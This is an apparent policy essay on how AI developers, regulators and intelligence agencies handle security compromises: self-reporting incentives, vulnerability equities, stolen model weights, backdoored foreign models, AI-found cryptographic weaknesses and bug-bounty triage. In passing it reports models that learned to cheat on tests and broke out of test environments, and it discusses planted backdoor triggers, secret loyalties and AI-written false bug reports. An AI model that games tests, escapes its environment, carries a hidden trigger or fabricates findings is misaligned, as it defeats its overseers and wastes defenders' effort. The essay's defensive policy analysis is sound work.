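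A daily penalty can discourage a company that is already late from reporting at all. Suppose the developer in the example has already hidden the theft for 200 days. Reporting now would cost it $200 million in penalties for certain, plus the $90 million from before. If it stays silent for another 200 days and still sees a 20 per cent chance of exposure, its expected cost is only $140 million (20 per cent of $700 million, which is the original $300 million plus $400 million in penalties). It will keep quiet unless the authority forgives more than three-quarters of the accumulated penalty. A law with daily penalties therefore needs a published discount for companies that report late, and a larger one for those that report on time. Neither SB 53 nor the reporting section of the FRONTIER Act's July text offers any discount.

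A company's report could also be used to prove other violations. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a large developer must follow its own published security rules, and breaking them carries the same daily penalty. A report of stolen weights could be the best evidence that the company broke those rules. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue for the penalties.

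A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure offers a better model. Once the government's detailed rules take effect, companies must report incidents within 72 hours, but courts may not admit the reports as evidence. A victim can still prove the same facts from the company's logs or by questioning its engineers. The law is right not to protect this other evidence, because otherwise a company could make its logs inadmissible by attaching them to a report just before a trial.

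### What lenient self-reporting has achieved elsewhere

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation some other way can avoid 75 per cent of that part. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

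Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that regulators then paid less attention to the facilities that had reported, and that those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies that reported may already have been trying to improve, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement, but its leniency does not seem to have made them careless.

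In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported themselves with those the agency found. The self-reported violations were typically minor and often concerned paperwork. An AI programme could easily get similar reports, with developers disclosing late documents but keeping quiet about a backdoor. Its managers should track how serious the reports are as well as how many arrive.

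Aviation gets more reports of dangerous mistakes by having an agency other than the regulator collect them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

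NASA removes names before adding the reports to a database that anyone can search. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases involving an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it will still waive the penalty as long as the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days and had no recent violations on record. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

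AI developers could use a similar scheme for near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. It would be less suitable for a theft of weights, because investigators need to know whose weights were stolen. Aviation reports also come from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, who have no share price to protect. An AI scheme open to individual engineers might therefore bring in more information than one open only to companies.

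### Sharing warnings with rivals

A developer can also warn its competitors directly, as United failed to do. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that do this for ordinary cyber threats. Nobody can sue a company for sharing signs of an attack or details of a vulnerability in the way the Act prescribes, and the exchange does not break antitrust law. Information shared with the federal government is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators may not use it against the company's lawful activities. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

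Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies and agencies sharing threat information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 per cent from 2020 to 2022, partly because one large contributor stopped sharing. The Act is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, at first for less than three months, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

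The Act fits some AI compromises much better than others. It covers the sort of information OpenAI gave JFrog when it reported the vulnerability. It probably doesn't cover an explanation of why the models had learned to cheat on tests, though other developers needed that at least as much. Models also broke out at Anthropic and Meta, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

For that kind of warning, developers have to rely on ordinary antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust case may discourage them from working together on safety, even if that fear has little basis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

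The fear is reasonable for some topics. If developers told one another when they planned to release or pause a model, they could restrict competition while claiming to act for safety. Telling a rival how a model escaped a test, or which planted documents turned up in the training data, carries much less of that risk. Congress could extend the 2015 Act's protection to facts that help another developer prevent the same failure, but not to information about prices, release dates or customers.

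### A safe harbour for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should check developers' claims about safety and security. One of its eight recommendations is for governments and developers to create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would depend on auditors following established good practice, and would have to avoid a "liability gap", presumably meaning that victims would have nobody to sue.

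The case for protecting auditors from liability is strong. An auditor who finds a backdoor shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit for looking for it, and few firms would take on the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. Protecting the developer is harder to justify, because a company could pay for an undemanding audit and then cite it in court to escape liability. If an audit costs $5 million and removes an expected liability of $30 million, a developer would buy it even if it expected to learn nothing.

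The limits of today's audits make this objection more serious. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a company can leave out, since the investigators did not get to examine the warning signs from May. If an outside review had earned OpenAI legal protection for the whole incident, that protection would have covered those warning signs too.

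As worded, the recommendation partly answers the objection, because it protects research and auditing without promising to forgive whatever an auditor finds. Legislators who also want to offer developers some leniency could borrow from the Audit Policy and waive the punitive part of a fine for failures that an audit uncovers and the developer promptly reports and repairs. They would leave victims' claims untouched and still take back any profit from the violation. The waiver should cover only what the auditor was free to examine, so a developer that didn't let investigators examine what happened in May would get no protection for failures that month.

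## When governments should pass on what they know

An auditor with full access to a developer's records can still miss a compromise if the only evidence is abroad. An intelligence agency might read a foreign service's messages and learn that it has an American company's model weights. The agency might also know the vulnerability the thieves used, because its own hackers found it or bought it from an exploit broker. A warning would help the developer, but it could expose the agency's source or close off one of its ways into foreign computers.

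Governments have written rules for only part of this problem. They use an "equities process", named for the interests at stake, to decide whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret.

### How the United States decides

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives the decision to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, runs the board's secretariat.

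An agency that learns of a new vulnerability that is not publicly known must submit it to the secretariat and recommend either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who then have five business days to respond. If they disagree, experts have seven business days to settle the matter before it goes to the board, which normally meets once a month and votes if necessary. Once the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should be told within seven business days where possible. A disputed vulnerability could therefore take about two months to reach the vendor, unless the board meets early. Each year, the board reconsiders every vulnerability it has kept secret.

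The charter favours disclosure unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. Board members consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police. They also consider how companies and allied governments would react on learning that the United States had known. The board can choose a middle course, such as telling allies in secret, publishing protective advice that doesn't describe the flaw, or informing the vendor indirectly.

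The charter's exceptions are wide. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company can restrict what the government may disclose, so an exploit seller who insists on a non-disclosure agreement may be able to stop the government from telling the vendor about a flaw. Sensitive operations are also exempt, and the details are in a classified annex. The charter also leaves out some weaknesses, including the misuse of a device's available features, and an official could argue that jailbreaks fall into this category.

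ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that it had reconsidered. The government did not know how many of the 39 the vendors had patched. Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the number submitted and the number excluded from review go only into a classified report to Congress, so the 39 could be nearly all the flaws the government had or a small fraction of them. The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative because they show that the yearly review sometimes leads the government to disclose a flaw it had kept secret.

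### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Later that year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it, but the company had reportedly not told the ministry promptly.

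The American process covers only flaws the government knows about, and private researchers don't have to report what they find. Under China's rule, the state learns of private discoveries, usually before a vendor could have a fix ready. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this could help Chinese agencies stockpile flaws. The ministry can also use early reports to warn Chinese users, so the rule doesn't prove that every report reaches a hacking unit, but the reports are an obvious source of flaws for one.

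### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart took more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. According to CyberScoop, others had found 0.87 per cent of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and Ablon and Bogart concluded that stockpiling could be reasonable.

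Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate of rediscovery. They looked for flaws that more than one party had reported, in software including Chrome and Android. In the revised version of their paper, the overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in these two products came within a month of the first report. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was this high, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or more aggressively examine those they keep.

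The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could not detect when a second party had found a flaw and also kept it secret, so their rediscovery rate is probably too low. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, many of them in products that many bounty hunters search at once. An agency's best exploits may rely on flaws that are harder to find. But flaws can't be rediscovered after a vendor repairs them, so the flaws in this study might have had higher rediscovery rates if they had stayed secret for years.

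An invented example shows how much the difference matters. A flaw gives an agency intelligence worth $20 million a year. A hostile group that found the flaw would do $200 million of damage before anyone noticed. Disclosing it would cost $5 million, because attackers would study the fix and target people who were slow to install it. The table treats all three rates as yearly, although only RAND's is, and assumes that anyone who finds the flaw is hostile.

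| Chance that someone else finds it | Expected damage from secrecy | Net result of keeping it | Net result of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | $11.4m | +$8.6m | −$5m |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | $25.4m | −$5.4m | −$5m |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | $43.8m | −$23.8m | −$5m |

The agency should keep the flaw secret if the chance of rediscovery is below 12.5 per cent. If half the people who might find it would report it to the vendor and do no harm, the threshold doubles to 25 per cent, and the agency should keep the flaw secret at all three rates. If the possible damage is $2 billion, because hospitals use the product, the threshold falls to 1.25 per cent, and the agency should disclose at all three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that when rediscovery is rare and flaws are long-lived, even a board acting in good faith would seldom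 vote to disclose.

### When AI does the searching

Both studies describe human researchers. In the earlier example of exploit prices, AI raised the chance that somebody else would find a flaw from 5 to 20 per cent a month, or from 46 to 93 per cent over a year. If a board reconsidered each secret flaw only once a year, somebody else would almost certainly have found it by the time of the review.

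AI models can also find flaws faster than a committee of ten agencies can debate them. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the browser maker Mozilla used one AI model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That is about seven times as many as the US government disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. The committee would do better to disclose flaws by default and debate only the few that an agency makes a special case for keeping secret.

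AI also lets the board test whether others could find a flaw, which it used to have to guess. An agency can give the vulnerable code to several publicly available models and see whether they find the flaw. If they do, it should disclose, since anyone can rent the same models. If they don't, a rival with a better model or more money could still find it. The agency would have to run the test on its own computers because, as ekr (2026) observes in a draft on AI security policy, users of hosted models have to send their data to the provider.

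### If a developer's weights have been stolen

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has copied an American developer's model weights. The equities process doesn't cover this, because its charter concerns vulnerabilities, and the theft is a compromise. The duty to warn, which has applied across the US intelligence agencies since 2015, doesn't cover it either, because it only requires them to warn people whom someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. The FBI notifies victims of hacking, but the intelligence agency would first have to decide to share what it knows.

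The board's criteria can still guide the decision. The usual argument for secrecy, that no adversary knows about the flaw, does not apply because the adversary already has the weights. The remaining reasons for secrecy are to protect the source and to keep watching the thief. But disclosure could let the developer fix the flaw before its next model is stolen the same way, which matters more with each model it trains.

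The agency should tell the FBI first, and the FBI should tell very few people at the company. At Trenchant, Peter Williams oversaw the investigation into his own thefts, so warning a senior manager could alert the thief. The FBI might approach the head of security and a director with no role in daily operations, after checking that neither had access to the route the thief used. It should speak to them in person. In 2015 an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into its network. The agent reached a technical contractor who wasn't sure the call was genuine, and The New York Times later reported that the committee's leaders did not learn of the problem for months.

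Governments should tell other frontier developers how the weights were stolen, since the same intelligence service may try the same route on them, but need not say whose weights it took. They can usually wait to tell the public until the developer has closed the route.

The details in a warning can expose its source. If only four foreign officers know the date of the theft and the developer starts examining that day's logs, those four will come under suspicion, and one of them may be the source. The FBI could instead ask the developer to review every large transfer over three months, perhaps as part of a security check at several companies. The developer would then find the evidence in its own records and could act on it without mentioning a spy. A vaguer warning is safer for the source but easier to ignore, so one person at the company may need a security clearance and a fuller explanation.

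The agency might want to delay telling the developer so it can identify an insider or see where the copy goes. That can justify a short wait, but the agency watching the thief shouldn't also decide how long the developer stays in danger. A sensible rule would give the agency two weeks and require an official outside the agency to approve any extension.

### If a foreign model has a backdoor

A backdoor in a foreign model fits the equities process better, because anyone who learns the trigger can exploit it. Suppose the NSA finds one in a Chinese model that American companies have downloaded and run themselves. The agency might want to keep this secret, especially if Chinese officials use the same model and the trigger would let American spies manipulate it. Secrecy would leave American users exposed to whoever planted the backdoor, and the number of those users should count heavily in the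 decision.

Telling the model's developer first, as one would with ordinary software, could be a mistake because the developer may have planted the backdoor. The developer may instead be a victim, as DeepSeek was of Pliny the Liberator, but even an honest developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The NSA should start with the large American users and the companies that host the model, which could block the trigger phrase or withdraw the model. It should publish the trigger only after that, because any criminal could use a published trigger against users who have not yet protected themselves.

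If the NSA found the backdoor by examining weights that anyone can download, disclosure reveals little beyond its ability to find backdoors, so protecting sources is a weak excuse for silence. If a spy supplied the trigger phrase, the NSA could pass it to trusted researchers without saying where it came from. The researchers could confirm it with a few queries and publish evidence that didn't depend on the spy. The foreign intelligence service might still wonder how they guessed the phrase, but a lucky find would be more believable if they also tested thousands of other phrases and published the whole experiment.

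### Project Glasswing

In 2026, AI developers came to hold the kind of secrets that the board was set up to consider. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything comparable.

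This was an equities decision by a private company, and it favoured defenders. The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities have been fixed, so attackers can no longer use them on updated browsers. But the defenders' head start was short. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned that August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

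Anthropic also decided who got the head start. A small water company or a volunteer maintaining free software needs protection as much as a large technology firm does, but is less likely to be invited. Politics can also interfere with access. Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic* argued that the US Defense Department had hurt itself by shutting out the company that now had the tool. A developer planning a similar programme should publish how it chooses participants and set a date for wider access.

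### The encryption weaknesses

Encryption posed a harder problem. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing them was easy to justify because neither attack affected a system in use. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks about more sensitive work had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

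On 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency also told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

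On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

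They did not mention a pause in research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that both companies and Google had paused this research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work with AI, limiting what commercial users could do, and getting a "first look" at significant findings.

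### How much to keep secret

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for a browser flaw. Mozilla can repair Firefox with an update, but replacing an encryption method means changing software and equipment worldwide. Until that was done, a published attack would be usable. Secrecy also has to cover the developers' own files. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and a pause leaves less to steal. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

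In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes the problems secrecy caused. Neither the companies nor NIST (2026), the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named the affected methods, so people with thousands of systems to upgrade could not tell where to begin. Soghoian fears a rushed changeover that breaks important systems. Clues about the problem also got out. One specialist inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption, and Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same. Skilled attackers can interpret those clues as easily as anyone, but ordinary administrators have only a rumour to work from.

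Another reason to tell people soon is that others might find the same weakness. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't said whether they were the same, but a capable laboratory in another country could plausibly find them too. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes available, so each month of delay adds messages that no later upgrade will protect.

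*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) treats careful disclosure and slowing research as separate questions, although the NSA's reported requests combine them. Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure when people need time to protect systems in use. She opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, although they are also making it harder for their models to help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

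She is right that a pause would not stop a rival and would leave defenders knowing less about what the rival might find. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft, because an adversary could steal a developer's poorly stored attack sooner than it could discover the attack itself. Limiting the work to a small team on isolated computers would reduce that risk without stopping the work. The methods should stay secret while people replace the vulnerable encryption, but the names of the affected standards should be published much earlier, once the largest operators have had a few weeks' warning, because everyone else needs them to plan.

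Giving the NSA the first look, as proposed, would be a mistake without limits. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. An agency that reads other countries' messages has a reason to want weaknesses to remain, and being told first would give it time to use them. The arrangement would resemble China's reporting rule, though it would cover far fewer discoveries. Developers could avoid much of the danger by sending each finding to NIST and the NSA on the same day, with a date by which NIST will name the affected standards unless the full equities board votes to wait.

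## Checking reports and preventing abuse

Someone has to check whether a report is true, regardless of whether it goes to NIST, a regulator or the developer. In the first stage, which security teams call triage, staff sort the reports, discard duplicates, try to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. Only then can engineers begin a repair. Offering a reward can add a great deal to this work but doesn't fund it.

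Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a careless report has a 1 per cent chance of acceptance. Sending one is worth $5 on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for that, but an AI model can produce one for a few cents. Someone who sends a hundred can expect to earn $500, and staff have to read them all.

### The curl bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. The project began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019 and ended payments on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. By then, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

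Stenberg was happy with those results, but the reports had become much worse. In earlier years more than 15 per cent had described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Many were AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist, and the well-written ones wasted the most time. One from December 2023 included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the reported flaw, and had to ask several rounds of questions before he could close the report that afternoon.

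He suspected that the money was a large part of the explanation. The evidence is mixed. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no meaningful increase in reports. Reports to curl did fall after it stopped paying, but it moved its reporting form to a different website at the same time, which may have put some people off.

In March the project returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without paying for reports. The number of reports doubled again, but their quality improved. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15 to 16 per cent were valid, although nearly all showed signs of AI assistance. Stenberg wrote that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore" in a post reproduced by API Evangelist (2026).

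Even good reports take work to handle. In *The pressure*, written in May, Stenberg described receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. For each real flaw, the curl team had to write a repair, work out which versions it affected and publish an explanation. The October release dealt with 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Before that, the team had refused all reports for the whole of July, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of one report that arrived anyway, and he ignored it. curl could take that risk because serious flaws in it are rare, but a frontier developer could hardly refuse reports for a month when one of them might disclose a theft.

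Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can take part. Attackers can read the same reports, and Stenberg accepts that risk in exchange for sharing the work. An AI developer could ask for public reports of harmless bugs, but not of a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon.

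In November, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. So curl no longer needed rewards to hear about flaws that AI can find in public code. A frontier developer may still need them to hear about compromises. Researchers get credit for helping to secure a famous program, but an employee who reports seeing a colleague copy model weights may get only trouble, and no outsider can discover the copying by scanning code.

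### Too few people to check or repair

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had financed curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. Software companies had funded it since 2012, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million. Node.js, one of the projects the program supported, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had shifted. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* found it unclear whether the worry was bad reports or too many good ones, but HackerOne's mention of repair suggests it was too many good ones.

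The programme had spent 80 per cent of its money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on repairing them. With a hypothetical budget of $1 million, a reward of $5,000 per flaw and a repair cost of $4,000, that split would pay for 160 discoveries and 50 repairs, leaving 110 known flaws open. The same budget could pay to both find and repair 111 flaws.

Google's open-source programme seems to have lacked people to check reports, a problem that more money for repairs would not have solved. In March 2026 Google began demanding stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws. These changes evidently weren't enough, because on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid.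 Google is redesigning this part of the programme and promises news in early 2027.

A programme can fall behind on checking reports even as their quality improves. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's programme. Reports had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42 per cent to 24 per cent. Showing that a reported problem doesn't exist takes an engineer at least an hour. At an hour each, the reports with nothing to fix would take about 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 people. At the earlier volume, even the peak rate of 42 per cent would have taken only about 420 hours.

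Regulators also receive floods of reports, even without AI. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people who had sent over 14,000 the year before. Mondaq's *New Sheriff, New Stats* reports that the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, up almost 19 per cent. The SEC can ban anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it banned five people in 2025. Staff can easily set aside thousands of messages from one sender, but they would find it much harder if an AI model sent them under thousands of names.

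### What a filter saves and what it loses

Suppose a developer receives 400 reports, of which 20 (5 per cent) are valid. Checking each one takes three hours, so checking them all takes 1,200 hours, or 60 hours per valid report. The developer then installs an automatic filter that keeps 80 per cent of valid reports and 10 per cent of invalid ones. The filter discards four valid reports and leaves staff with 16 valid and 38 invalid ones. Checking these takes 162 hours, or about 10 hours per valid report.

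The filter has also saved 1,038 hours. If an hour costs $150, that is about $156,000, or $39,000 for each valid report lost. The filter is worth having if the average lost report is worth less than that, as most reports of minor software flaws are. A report that someone has stolen the model is certainly worth more. Ellis adds that rejecting a report of a real flaw can do more harm than the flaw, because the researcher may stop reporting and the next person to find the flaw may be a criminal.

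A person should therefore check any claim of a compromise. If 20 of the 400 reports contain one, checking them all takes at most 60 hours. Spammers who learn of this will claim theft in every report, so the person could spend 15 minutes on each claim and continue only if it includes a detail the developer can look up, such as an account or the time of a transfer.

The developer also needs to know how many valid reports its filter rejects. Checking a random tenth of the 346 rejected reports would take about 105 hours and would probably miss all four valid ones. It would take less time to run the filter on old reports that turned out to be true and count how many it rejects. This works less well for reports from insiders, because the developer may have few old ones.

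The best way to save time is to ask for evidence that a machine can check. A proposed change to curl's code must pass about 200 automatic tests before a maintainer looks at it. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google's Android and Chrome programmes now prefer short reports containing little more than a working demonstration. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious curl flaw and included everything needed to reproduce it, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

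Even when a report includes a demonstration, a person still has to decide whether the behavior it shows matters. In November, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with demonstrations. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five of them as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

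### Testing a claimed compromise

A person who reports a compromise often has nothing a machine can run. What they can prove depends on what they saw.

| Claim | What an informant can show | How to test it | What stays unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the weights | A sample of the numbers | Compare it with the developer's saved versions of the model | How many copies exist; often, who has them |
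| A model has a backdoor | The trigger and, ideally, some of the planted data | Try the trigger on versions saved before and after the alleged tampering | That there is no other trigger; often, who planted it |
| Managers hid a test result | The test's name and date, the file name, and who saw it | Demand the file; repeat the test on the same version of the model | Why they hid it; what a deleted file contained |

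A matching sample of the weights is strong evidence that somebody had access to them. It also helps to date the theft, because the weights change throughout training and the sample shows which version the thief copied. The developer should accept a close match as well as an exact one, because a thief may have rounded the weights to save space or trained the model further.

The sample doesn't prove that a copy of the model has left the developer's servers, since an employee could take a few thousand numbers from the original and invent the rest of the story. The developer could ask for more numbers, from places in the model that it picks at random. Anyone with a full copy could supply them, but so could a dishonest employee with access to the original. A correct answer is therefore convincing if it comes from an outsider. A failure to answer is weak evidence against the report, because an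 honest witness may have seen only one file.

Confirming a match too quickly is also risky. A thief could pose as an informant, then show the developer's reply to a buyer as proof that the stolen material is genuine. The developer should acknowledge the report but not confirm the match until it knows more about the sender, even though this leaves an honest informant waiting.

The evidence is weaker if the informant has only seen a suspicious service that behaves like the developer's model. A rival can train its own model to imitate the answers of the developer's model without having its weights.

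Jailbreakers search for odd strings of text that make a normal model misbehave, and an accuser could present one of these as a backdoor's planted trigger. The developer has to rule this out, and can start by testing the string on versions of the model saved before the alleged tampering. An ordinary weakness would probably affect those versions too, whereas a planted trigger should not. The informant should also write down what the trigger does before anyone tests it, and the testers should mix it with decoys. If the predicted behaviour follows the trigger in 45 of 50 trials and the decoys in one of 1,000, chance is not a plausible explanation. Finding the planted examples in the training data would settle most remaining doubts.

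A secret loyalty is harder to confirm because it may have no fixed trigger and because, as Lamerton and Roger found, even an untampered model can give answers that look loyal. Testers should ask an untampered version the same questions and count only the difference as evidence.

When a developer is accused of hiding test results, someone outside the company must investigate. An employee can help without taking the file by recording its hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, and reconstructing a long report from its code is impractical. If the employee sends the code to a regulator in March and the developer produces an edited file in June, the edited file's code will not match. But if the developer has deleted the file, the regulator cannot recover its contents from the code.

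Repeating the test on a saved copy of the model can confirm that the danger is real, but not that managers knew about it. Managers might also say, perhaps truthfully, that they withheld the first result because they thought the test was faulty. An informant's award should therefore depend on what investigators can confirm, such as the existence of the result, and not on proof of a manager's motive.

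### False accusations

A competitor, a hostile state or an investor betting against a developer could falsely report a backdoor to frighten the developer's customers. Even a false report can do damage, because no test can prove that a large model has no backdoor.

A refundable deposit is one way to discourage false reports. In the $500 bounty example, a careless report was worth $5 to its sender. A $10 deposit, returned only if the report is valid or was made in good faith, would turn that gain into a loss. Stenberg considered charging for reports to curl and decided against it. International payments and refunds would create more work, and the charge would deter some people with real findings. A deposit would be worse for an employee, because the payment could reveal their name. A $10 deposit also won't stop a competitor who hopes to take millions of dollars in business, so deposits suit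 only routine bounty reports.

The authority should use confidentiality and penalties to deter deliberate lies. If it keeps an accusation secret until it has tested the evidence, a false accuser gains little from reporting to it. But secrecy also protects a guilty developer. Letting the informant take the evidence to another authority after, say, 60 days would limit that protection. The penalty should apply only to people who knew that their claim was false, or honest employees who aren't sure what they saw will keep quiet.

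Another remedy is to judge senders by their record. In June 2026 Apple began limiting how many reports each researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days, though they can ask for a higher one (Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). Ellis accepts such limits as a temporary measure but thinks they are the wrong long-term solution, because a flaw is just as dangerous no matter who finds it.

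A sender's reputation is a poor guide to the reports that matter most here. Stenberg says most reports to curl come from people who have never sent the project one, and a witness to a theft of weights will probably make only one such report in their life. A good reputation doesn't guarantee a good report either, as Anthropic's 45 claims showed. A developer can use a sender's record to decide which reports to read first, but shouldn't use it to turn anyone away.

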